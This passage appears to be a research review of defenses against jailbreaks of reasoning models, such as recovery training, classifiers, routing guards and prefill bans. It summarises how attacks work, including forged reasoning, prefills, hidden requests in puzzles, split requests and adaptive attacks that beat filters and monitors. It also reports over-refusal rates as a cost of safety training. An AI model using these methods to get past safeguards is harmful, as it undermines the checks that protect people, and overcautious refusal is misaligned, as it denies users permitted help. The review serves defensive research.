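STAR-1's main drawback is over-refusal. Two models trained on STAR-1 answered an average of only 68.9% of XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Adding 915 harmless examples to the training data raised this to 78.1%, but average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

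### RECAP starts from another model's mistakes

Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, trains a model to recover from flawed reasoning:

1. A weakly aligned 7-billion-parameter model writes five traces for each harmful request. A safety classifier helps to select an unsafe one.
2. The researchers fine-tune a copy of that model on STAR-1's harmful requests, which makes it overcautious. They collect its reasoning about harmless requests, which tends toward refusal.
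3. The model being trained starts from 500 words of this flawed reasoning on half of the safety-related requests. On the rest, it starts from scratch.
4. It writes 16 continuations, each ending in an answer. The reward depends on the answer, which must be safe if the request is harmful and helpful if the request is harmless.
5. Reinforcement learning favors the better continuations. It adjusts only the tokens that the model wrote itself, so the model does not learn to produce the flawed opening.

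Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, a harmless question about stopping a program. If the reasoning supplied to the model ends in a decision to refuse, the model earns the reward only by reversing that decision and helping. The method needs some continuations to earn more reward than others, so it strengthens recoveries that the model can already make some of the time.

The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models are prone to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. No flawed reasoning was added to the mathematics problems. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

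| Training | ASR, StrongREJECT | ASR, StrongREJECT with flawed reasoning | ASR, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 42.2% | 55.0% | 75.6% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| SafeChain | 32.0% | 39.6% | 53.4% | 90.4% | 79.4% |
| STAR-1 | 23.0% | 40.6% | 24.5% | 78.4% | 81.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 3.2% | 20.8% | 27.1% | 78.0% | 82.2% |
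| RECAP | 0.3% | 1.3% | 11.3% | 91.9% | 83.6% |

The fourth row is the fairest comparison because it used the same requests and learning method, but without the flawed openings. RECAP improved on it even on WildJailbreak, which does not involve inserted reasoning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, RECAP also lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak from 22.4% to 8.4%, but over-refusal on XSTest did not differ.

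The flaws seem to be essential. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe openings instead, the model became less safe than when they supplied none, presumably because it could earn the reward just by following the openings. Supplying flawed openings for every harmful request also worked less well than supplying them for half, because the model got no practice in starting safely by itself.

RECAP also seems to teach a model more than how to spot where inserted text ends. On StrongREJECT requests with flawed reasoning inserted, 68.9% of the first signs of self-reflection came after the first quarter of the model's own continuation. In one example, where unusual characters disguised the request, the model decoded it before noticing the problem and changing course.

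### Self-ReSET starts from the model's own mistakes

The flawed reasoning that RECAP uses comes from another model and stays the same throughout training. The model being trained may fail in ways that this reasoning does not cover, and its failures change as it learns. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposed collecting the model's own failures during training instead.

A second model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels each token in the reasoning as safe or unsafe. When two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe, the software cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores the opening with the request. The store holds 256 openings and discards the oldest first, so it reflects the model's recent failures. Training resumes from these openings whenever there are any. A continuation earns a reward of 1 if its answer is safe and, for a harmless request, isn't a refusal. Otherwise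 it earns 0.

In a test on 2,935 partial traces, 94.2% of the monitor's unsafe labels were correct, but its error counts imply that it missed about a third of the unsafe traces. Training may therefore give the model little practice in recovering from the failures that are hardest to notice.

The researchers trained on 3,000 plain requests, half of them harmful, and compared the methods on three models. To test H-CoT, they took prompts that its designers had written for DeepSeek-R1 and ran them on two smaller models distilled from R1. None of the training used H-CoT prompts.

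| Training | Qwen-7B: ASR, WildJailbreak | Qwen-7B: ASR, H-CoT | Llama-8B: ASR, WildJailbreak | Llama-8B: ASR, H-CoT | Llama-8B: XSTest answered | Llama-8B: AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 51.9% | 100% | 51.2% | 100% | 96.4% | 44.4% |
| SafeChain | 40.4% | 99.0% | 36.0% | 99.5% | 100% | 37.5% |
| STAR-1 | 25.0% | 99.0% | 16.0% | 99.5% | 85.2% | 47.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 29.5% | 97.0% | 12.2% | 99.0% | 91.2% | 46.5% |
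| RECAP | 25.1% | 98.0% | 7.0% | 89.5% | 94.4% | 43.5% |
| Self-ReSET | 8.7% | 76.5% | 5.4% | 63.0% | 98.4% | 47.1% |

Self-ReSET was the only method that made H-CoT much less successful on both models, but most of the attacks still worked. Part of the reason may be that H-CoT puts its forged reasoning in the user's message, whereas recovery training puts the flawed text in the model's own trace.

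The comparison probably understates how well RECAP works. RECAP's code was not yet public, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it and used their own yes-or-no reward. Peng and colleagues had found that replacing a graded score with a yes-or-no reward raised RECAP's ASR on WildJailbreak from 11.3% to 17.9%, because a yes-or-no reward gives the model less information.

The two teams also got different results on Qwen3 models. Peng and colleagues reported that RECAP halved the ASR on WildJailbreak for Qwen3-4B, from 19.3% with reinforcement learning alone to 9.4%. Zhang and colleagues found that RECAP slightly raised the ASR for Qwen3-8B, from 17.2% to 19.8%, while Self-ReSET lowered it to 4.9%. The two teams used different model sizes, rewards and judges.

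It is less clear whether a model needs to practice on its own mistakes. When Peng and colleagues took the flawed reasoning from a small Llama model instead of a Qwen one, RECAP's results on Qwen3-4B hardly changed. That suggests the source matters little, but both sources were outside models. Self-ReSET's advantage supports using the model's own mistakes, but the method also keeps updating its examples during training, which could explain some of the gain.

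### Unseen attacks and adaptive attackers

Peng and colleagues tested RECAP against three more attacks that its training had not included. CodeAttack disguises a request as a programming task, ReNeLLM rewrites it inside a harmless scenario, and GCG uses the model's gradients to find a suffix that makes the reasoning start by going along with the request. On the Llama-8B model, these attacks succeeded on 12% to 21% of requests after RECAP, compared with 29% to 48% after reinforcement learning alone. With Self-ReSET, attacks from FORTRESS, a set of jailbreaks written by experts, succeeded 12% to 23% of the time across three models. These are large improvements, but an attacker who can try several methods would probably still find one that works.

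An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defense. In one designed by Peng and colleagues, the attacker lets the model recover, tells it to disregard the earlier discussion, and inserts the flawed reasoning again. After three rounds, ASR had risen from 1.3% to 2.6% with RECAP, and from 20.8% to 30.4% with reinforcement learning alone. The attack targets the recovery directly, but it follows a fixed script regardless of the model's replies. The main tests of STAR-1 and Self-ReSET used prompts or traces prepared in advance, so they provide less evidence about a determined attacker.

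### If the reasoning stage is skipped

A model that has learned to correct itself while reasoning may have no defense if an attacker ends the reasoning early. Chen and colleagues' forged verdict makes the reasoning look finished, and it succeeded on nearly every request to a model trained on SafeChain. Wang and colleagues' main tests of STAR-1 did not cut the reasoning short.

RECAP did better in a similar test. Peng and colleagues replaced the whole trace with flawed reasoning and closed it, so the model had to answer at once. The ASR on StrongREJECT was 1.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one, compared with 29.7% and 26.5% with reinforcement learning alone. RECAP's training also adjusts the answer tokens, which may be why some of the protection remains when the model cannot reason. But the attack did not also supply the start of an answer, and Struppek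 and colleagues found that doing both was highly effective against gpt-oss-120b.

Zhang and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They collected unsafe traces that each model had written in response to WildJailbreak prompts, then made the model continue its own traces from different points. The table shows the share of safe answers.

| Model | RECAP, first 50 tokens | RECAP, full trace | Self-ReSET, first 50 tokens | Self-ReSET, full trace |
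|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 38.9% | 14.5% | 74.8% | 39.7% |
| Llama-8B | 72.4% | 40.7% | 82.1% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 40.6% | 87.7% | 81.1% |

Recovery became harder as the unsafe reasoning grew longer. RECAP's figures are far below the 96% to 98% safety that its designers measured when they replaced the entire reasoning trace. Their tests used plain requests, whereas these prompts were jailbreaks that had already led the model into unsafe reasoning. Protection against forged reasoning may therefore be much weaker when the request is also disguised.

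### False histories and long reasoning

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues also trained models to resist invented exchanges in the conversation history. Their defense, ARCF, adds four such exchanges to half of the training examples but keeps the correct answer as the target. It works with supervised training or reinforcement learning. The table gives the ASR of final answers for the reinforcement learning version on three models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

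| Model | 16 false exchanges: no added training | 16 false exchanges: reinforcement learning alone | 16 false exchanges: with ARCF | H-CoT: reinforcement learning alone | H-CoT: with ARCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 63.3% | 14.0% | 0.8% | 68% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0% | 11.3% | 2.5% | 80% | 60% |
| Qwen-14B | 93.5% | 80.5% | 0.3% | 74% | 62% |

Training on conversations of four exchanges also protected the models in conversations of sixteen, so they had learned more than how to recognize one conversation length. The protection carried over less well to H-CoT, which was not in the training. It helped two models but made the third slightly more vulnerable. Judging by the scores, this test seems to have used only 50 prompts, so a difference of six percentage points is three prompts. ARCF did better against another attack absent from training, in which flawed reasoning is placed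 in the trace. That attack succeeded on 3% to 8% of requests.

The H-CoT figures also show how hard it is to compare defenses across papers. After reinforcement learning alone, the Llama-8B model resisted 32% of H-CoT prompts in this study but 1% in Zhang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different training data, prompts and judges. The gap between their results is almost as large as Self-ReSET's improvement on that model.

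ARCF also reduced over-refusal. When harmless requests followed sixteen invented refusals, the three models trained with ARCF answered 84% to 87% of them, compared with 29% to 62% for models trained with reinforcement learning alone. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original models' accuracy. Combining ARCF with STAR-style training, which used only harmful requests, blocked every jailbreak that used false exchanges, but the resulting models answered only 21% to 39% of harmless requests.

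With sixteen false exchanges, 43% of the trained Llama-8B model's reasoning traces were still unsafe, although fewer than 1% of its answers were. This matters wherever users can see the trace.

Wu and colleagues proposed reducing the loss of safety during long reasoning by repeating the prompt after the reasoning. This needs no training, but it had only a limited effect on Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-14B, refusals rose by 6.2 percentage points under FlipAttack, 0.4 under a persuasion attack and 7.6 under ArtPrompt, which hides words in pictures made of text characters. The two models' gains may not be comparable, because the starting figures for Qwen3-14B match the paper's earlier results with an added instruction to reason at length, while those for Qwen3-8B match the results without it.

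Recovery training might help more, but the main tests of RECAP and Self-ReSET did not use long harmless puzzles like those in Chain-of-Thought Hijacking. Both methods teach a model to turn away from reasoning that has become unsafe, but reasoning about a Sudoku contains nothing unsafe until the model reaches the harmful request.

### Can a model tell that it did not write the text?

A model could also protect itself by noticing that someone else wrote its supposed reasoning. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (June 2026), by researchers including several from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this ability in existing models without training them for it.

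The main test used harmless preferences, such as whether a model preferred indie or blockbuster games, so that safety training would not affect the results. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text that usually argued for the other choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. They measured detection by asking the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text, and resistance by checking whether it returned to its usual choice.

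Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their location, and never wrongly disowned its own text. The paper combines the two rates as

balanced accuracy = (share of inserted text detected + share of own text accepted) / 2

A model that detects 35% of inserted reasoning and accepts 100% of its own has an average accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. More detailed questions and time to reason greatly improved detection, and the highest detection rate for inserted reasoning was 95%. Warning models also raised detection, but it led them to wrongly reject more of their own text.

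In 32% to 40% of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 either noticed the insertion and followed it anyway, or returned to its usual choice without noticing. A mismatch with the model's style mainly affected whether it noticed the insertion, while a mismatch with its preferences mainly affected whether it followed the insertion. An attacker who imitates the model's style, as Ye and colleagues did, would therefore make the insertion harder to detect. Recovery training does not depend on detection, since it rewards a safe answer regardless of who wrote the reasoning.

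The ability also varied across settings. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on records of software work but scored close to chance on chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 also relied partly on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident, and removing the tags changed its answers. In another experiment, 14 models continued conversations that contained replaced turns, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement unprompted.

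These results do not show how well the ability protects against jailbreaks, because the main test involved no harmful requests. The closed models also received the inserted reasoning as a visible block in the answer rather than in their actual reasoning trace.

Prefill awareness also makes defenses harder to test. Researchers often insert bad reasoning to see whether a model recovers, but a model may reject the inserted text because it looks unlike its own writing, and still follow equally bad reasoning that it produces itself. Testing a model on unsafe traces it wrote itself, as Zhang and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

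## Which safeguards around the model have held?

Classifiers that screen for a few severe dangers have the best record, although outside experts and an automated attack have each broken a version of them. Most other published safeguards failed once attackers redesigned their methods to beat them. Capability-Routed Guard, a defense from August 2026, stopped most attacks on reasoning but has been tested against only one attack designed to beat it.

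Unlike recovery training, these safeguards leave the model's weights unchanged, so a company can add many of them to a model it did not build. They protect only hosted services, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A defense that stops a list of old attacks may do nothing against a new one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose a method to suit each defense. Some methods were programs that wrote prompts, scored the results and built on the best ones. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Success exceeded 90% against most of the defenses:

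- **Added instructions.** Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Standard prompt injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. An optimized safety instruction called RPO, meant to stop jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time.
- **Filters.** Prompt injections got past three detectors, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth 71% of the time. The attacking program could see each detector's confidence score, which a real service might hide.

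On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded on every case. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their study did not examine attacks on reasoning separately.

Even an attacker with little skill can benefit from trying again. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested two small chat models on 300 HarmBench requests, first with fixed prompts and then with another language model making up to ten attempts per request. The defense combines spotlighting with a safety reminder, then has the model reread its own answer in a new conversation and withhold it if it looks harmful.

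| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

With fixed prompts, the reminder and spotlighting look equally good on Llama. With ten attempts, spotlighting is about twice as easy to beat.

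Most of the attacker's gain on Qwen came from repeated attempts. On a sample of 100 requests, the attacker beat the layered defense on 48 when able to read the replies and on 41 when told only that each attempt had failed. AutoRAN was also only slightly less effective when researchers hid the target's reasoning.

The check on the answer contributed more to the defense than adding a second instruction to the prompt. With fixed prompts on Qwen, it lowered the attack success rate from 18.3% to 9.7%. The full layered defense raised false refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama, but the check accounted for only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that a different configuration could cause fewer false refusals.

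An initial defense protected only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier missed 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

### Classifiers for the gravest dangers

Anthropic trains its own classifiers for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and block.

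*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around that design. Attackers either split a harmful request into pieces across harmless-looking text or had the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the question. Both methods exploit the same weakness as the puzzle and cipher attacks. Two attacks that combined splitting with disguised answers also made the model less capable, cutting Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

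The fix was to judge the answer together with the question. Anthropic then made the system cheaper by adding a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations the model computes anyway. At each token, it calculates

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. In training, the researchers averaged the score before conversion over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger a refusal. They also gave the most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. Otherwise, a harmful exchange with a long innocent opening would have taught the probe to treat the opening as suspicious.

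The probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The combination works better than either alone, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic paid people to try to get each version to answer eight questions about these weapons. It counted an attack as high-risk if more than five answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

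| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Computing cost compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% |

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the last system, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in that much detail. The system would have refused 0.05% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. That rate is not comparable with false refusal rates on XSTest, whose prompts are designed to sound dangerous.

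The gain in safety is less certain than the savings. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The paid testers also found no universal jailbreak (one that works across most questions in a field) that got the third system to answer all eight questions fully. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

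In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated attack that beats Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for GPT-5. The attacker needs to know only whether each input was blocked. More than 3,700 hours of human attacks on Constitutional Classifiers had previously produced only one complete success. Developing the new attack triggers many warnings, so UK AISI suggests that providers look for patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone.

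Attackers in Anthropic's tests could choose their own methods, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report separate results for forged reasoning or long puzzles. When they analyzed the probe, they also cut each exchange to 20,000 tokens, less than half the length of the longest reasoning traces in the study of Chain-of-Thought Hijacking.

### Capability-Routed Guard

Capability-Routed Guard tackles attacks on reasoning more directly by keeping the suspicious text away from the model. It can protect a closed model because it needs no access to the weights or the hidden trace. Liu and colleagues use a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a controller:

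1. The controller reads the prompt and records what the user is really asking for, which context the target model needs, and how much harmful ability a faithful answer would provide. It does not treat any reasoning, roles or rules in the prompt as instructions for the target.
2. A second call to the controller turns this record into a risk score r from 0 to 5.
3. The software blocks the request if r is at or above a high threshold, allows it if r is below a low one, and gives it restricted treatment in between. It also restricts a high-scoring request that is merely common knowledge, and a low-scoring one with a suspicious disguise.
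4. If the request goes ahead, the target sees a cleaned-up version without the puzzle or story. Under restricted treatment, the software also limits the target's reasoning, for example to 1,024 tokens on Gemini.
5. An audit called TraceCheck compares the target's answer, and any visible reasoning, with the task from step 1.
6. If the target or the provider's filter refuses a request that the controller judged harmless, a fallback model gives a short answer instead.

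Suppose someone hides a request for a dangerous recipe at the end of a Sudoku puzzle. An ordinary filter checks a page that is all Sudoku except for one odd sentence. The controller has to state what the task is, and a correct statement would reveal the request for the recipe.

Liu and colleagues compared the guard with Llama Guard 3 and four other defenses. Answer-Then-Check reviews a drafted answer before release, Goal Priority adds instructions to put safety first, SecurityLingua compresses the prompt to expose its intent, and IntentionReasoner infers a request's intent and rewrites risky requests. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

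| Attack | No defense | Llama Guard 3 | Answer-Then-Check | SecurityLingua | Goal Priority | IntentionReasoner | Capability-Routed Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | 100% | 98% | 95% | 91% | 85% | 55% | 12% |
| Mousetrap | 78% | 67% | 15% | 26% | 1% | 57% | 0% |
| SEAL | 100% | 100% | 83% | 80% | 42% | 94% | 4% |
| AutoRAN | 57% | 34% | 16% | 22% | 8% | 12% | 2% |
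| FicDetail | 97% | 12% | 9% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 0% |

Most of the older defenses handled FicDetail and AutoRAN fairly well but failed against the puzzles and stacked ciphers. A test with only one or two attacks could therefore have made any of them look strong. Capability-Routed Guard also kept the success rate of every attack at or below 15% on o4-mini, and below 17% on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max.

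Removing TraceCheck raised the success rate of Chain-of-Thought Hijacking on Gemini from 12% to 26%, so the controller alone missed about a quarter of the attacks. Replacing the structured record with a simple filter raised false refusals on XSTest from 12.0% to 28.4%. Limiting reasoning probably explains little of the protection, since low reasoning effort did not protect GPT-5-mini from Chain-of-Thought Hijacking.

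With the full guard, false refusals on XSTest rose from 11.4% to 12.0% on Gemini and from 4.8% to 8.8% on o4-mini. These rates count a request as answered if the fallback model answers it, so some users get a brief reply from the fallback instead of the model they chose. Without the fallback, the false-refusal rate nearly doubles. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the controller, false refusals fell to 3.2%, well below the rate with no defense, probably because the fallback answered harmless questions that the target would have refused.

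The reported delays cover only attacks that the guard stopped, many of which never reached the target. A harmless question has to pass through both controller calls, the target, and the audit, so its delay could be longer.

The controller is a language model that reads hostile text, so an attacker can try to mislead it. Liu and colleagues tested this with a version of Chain-of-Thought Hijacking whose designer knew the controller's instructions and the routing rules. More requests got past the first stage, but TraceCheck caught the extra harmful answers, so the attack's success rate did not rise. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack on one model, and the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their designers' own tests.

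### Interrupting the reasoning

A provider that can see the model's internal state can step in before the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningGuard*, insert a short reminder into the reasoning trace at the point where the model stops restating the request and starts working on it. To find that point, the software calculates how much attention each token receives from the tokens that follow it:

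a_j = average weight on token j, across all attention heads and all later tokens in a short window

The software picks the token with the highest a_j in a window of at most 25 tokens and adds the reminder right after that token. The reminder interrupts the model with an instruction to be responsible and to check whether it should answer. The model then writes ten short continuations, and the software keeps the one with the highest attention to the reminder.

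The timing of the reminder mattered on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Placing it at the very start caused many more unnecessary refusals. Placing it after the first sentence left the model complying with 45% of unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, compared with 16% when attention was used to choose the point.

The next table shows how often GPT-4o gave the worst harmfulness score to the final answers of two models distilled from R1. PAIR uses a second language model to refine its prompts.

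| Attack | Qwen-7B, no defense | Qwen-7B, ReasoningGuard | Llama-8B, no defense | Llama-8B, ReasoningGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AdvBench) | 32% | 2% | 22% | 0% |
| GCG | 46% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| PAIR | 46% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| AutoRAN | 22% | 0% | 16% | 6% |
| Mousetrap | 46% | 12% | 74% | 10% |

All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each test used 50 prompts. ReasoningGuard added only 5% to 9% to the running time, but it lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.9% to 84.5%. It also helped less on three other reasoning models, where average compliance with SORRY-Bench requests fell from 36.4% to 23.5%.

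Two of the attacks, AutoRAN and Mousetrap, target reasoning models. The main tests did not include an attacker who knew about the reminder and planned for it. Peng and colleagues' adaptive attack on RECAP, which tells a recovered model to disregard its earlier discussion, would be a natural test. The defense also needs the model's attention weights, so only the provider or someone running an open-weight model can use it.

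The monitor that Wang and colleagues built to stop runaway reasoning can also interrupt a trace. It cut the success rate of attacks that steer a model to a wrong conclusion to below 0.5%. However, it checks for faulty reasoning, so it could miss a plan for a crime that is logically sound.

### Refusing model turns written by the attacker

When Brůna and colleagues ran their prefill tests in 2026, OpenAI's interfaces ignored any prefill and generated a new response, and some recent Claude models rejected prefills. Blocking prefills in either way gives a firmer guarantee than any classifier, because an attacker cannot deliver a prefill however well it is written.

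A ban on prefills has to cover every interface to the model. One provider had stopped accepting prefills through its main interface but still accepted them through another. The researchers used that second interface for their attack, then reported the problem to the affected providers in May 2026. Blocking access to the reasoning trace alone is not enough, because putting imitation reasoning at the start of the answer also worked.

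Interface rules do nothing about forged reasoning in the user's own message, such as Chen and colleagues' forged plans.

### Ranking the defenses

A low attack success rate is stronger evidence for a defense if skilled people have tried hard to break it. The ranking below therefore puts more weight on the hardest test each defense has faced than on its best score.

| Rank | Defense | Hardest test | Main limit |
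|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interfaces that refuse model turns from users | The rule removes the attacker's access | Stops only prefills, and only if every route is closed |
| 2 | Anthropic's weapons classifiers | 1,736 hours of paid attacks on the latest version | Narrow subject; attackers broke earlier versions |
| 3 | Capability-Routed Guard | Five reasoning attacks and one adaptive attack | Adaptive test on one model; no outside test |
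| 4 | Layered input and output checks | Ten attempts per request | Up to 45% success; small chat models only |
| 5 | ReasoningGuard | Four known attacks, two of them aimed at reasoning | No attack designed around it; mostly small models |
| 6 | Spotlighting, safety instructions and general filters | Adaptive programs and human attackers | Success usually above 90% |

The order of third and fourth place is debatable. Bayoumi and colleagues ran the broader adaptive test, but their defense often failed. Capability-Routed Guard could drop to fourth if outside researchers attack it as persistently.

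### Known attacks on newer models

Models also change between releases, so an old attack can fail even without a new safeguard. H-CoT worked on o1 almost every time in January 2025, but far less often on o3 and GPT-5 later. Fixed encodings almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, while forged plans have remained more effective. Liu and colleagues' retests of Chain-of-Thought Hijacking and SEAL without a defense covered only 2025 models, and both attacks still reached a 100% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

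The largest recent test of Claude models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used general attacks, none specific to reasoning. One was a tree search, and another used a persuasion technique to reword each request once, without seeing any reply. Each attack covered 7,826 requests per model.

| Attack and measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
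| Tree search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Tree search, cybersecurity requests | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Tree search, child-safety requests | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, attempts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes mostly from giving no reply more often. Its resistance to persuasion is real by this measure, and Fable 5.1 lost most of it. But Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacking model, which may have written better prompts. Child-safety failures fell by almost half, which is hard to attribute to the newer attacking model.

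The near-zero rates on cybersecurity may come from classifiers around the Fable models. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports that these classifiers detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. If that had happened throughout Franco's test, Fable 5 should have failed about as often as Opus 4.8. Perhaps the service Franco used returned an empty reply instead, which would help explain Fable 5's many missing answers.

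Similarly, Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with classifiers added, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. It concedes that the classifiers still block some harmless work, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch.

That report is compatible with Franco's 1,282 confirmed harmful answers from the same model, because a jailbreak can work on a single request without giving access to a whole field of dangerous knowledge. The same distinction mattered in June 2026, when the US government ordered access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended. Anthropic described the jailbreak behind the order as potentially "narrow, non-universal" and still maintained that nobody had found a universal one (Willison, 2026).
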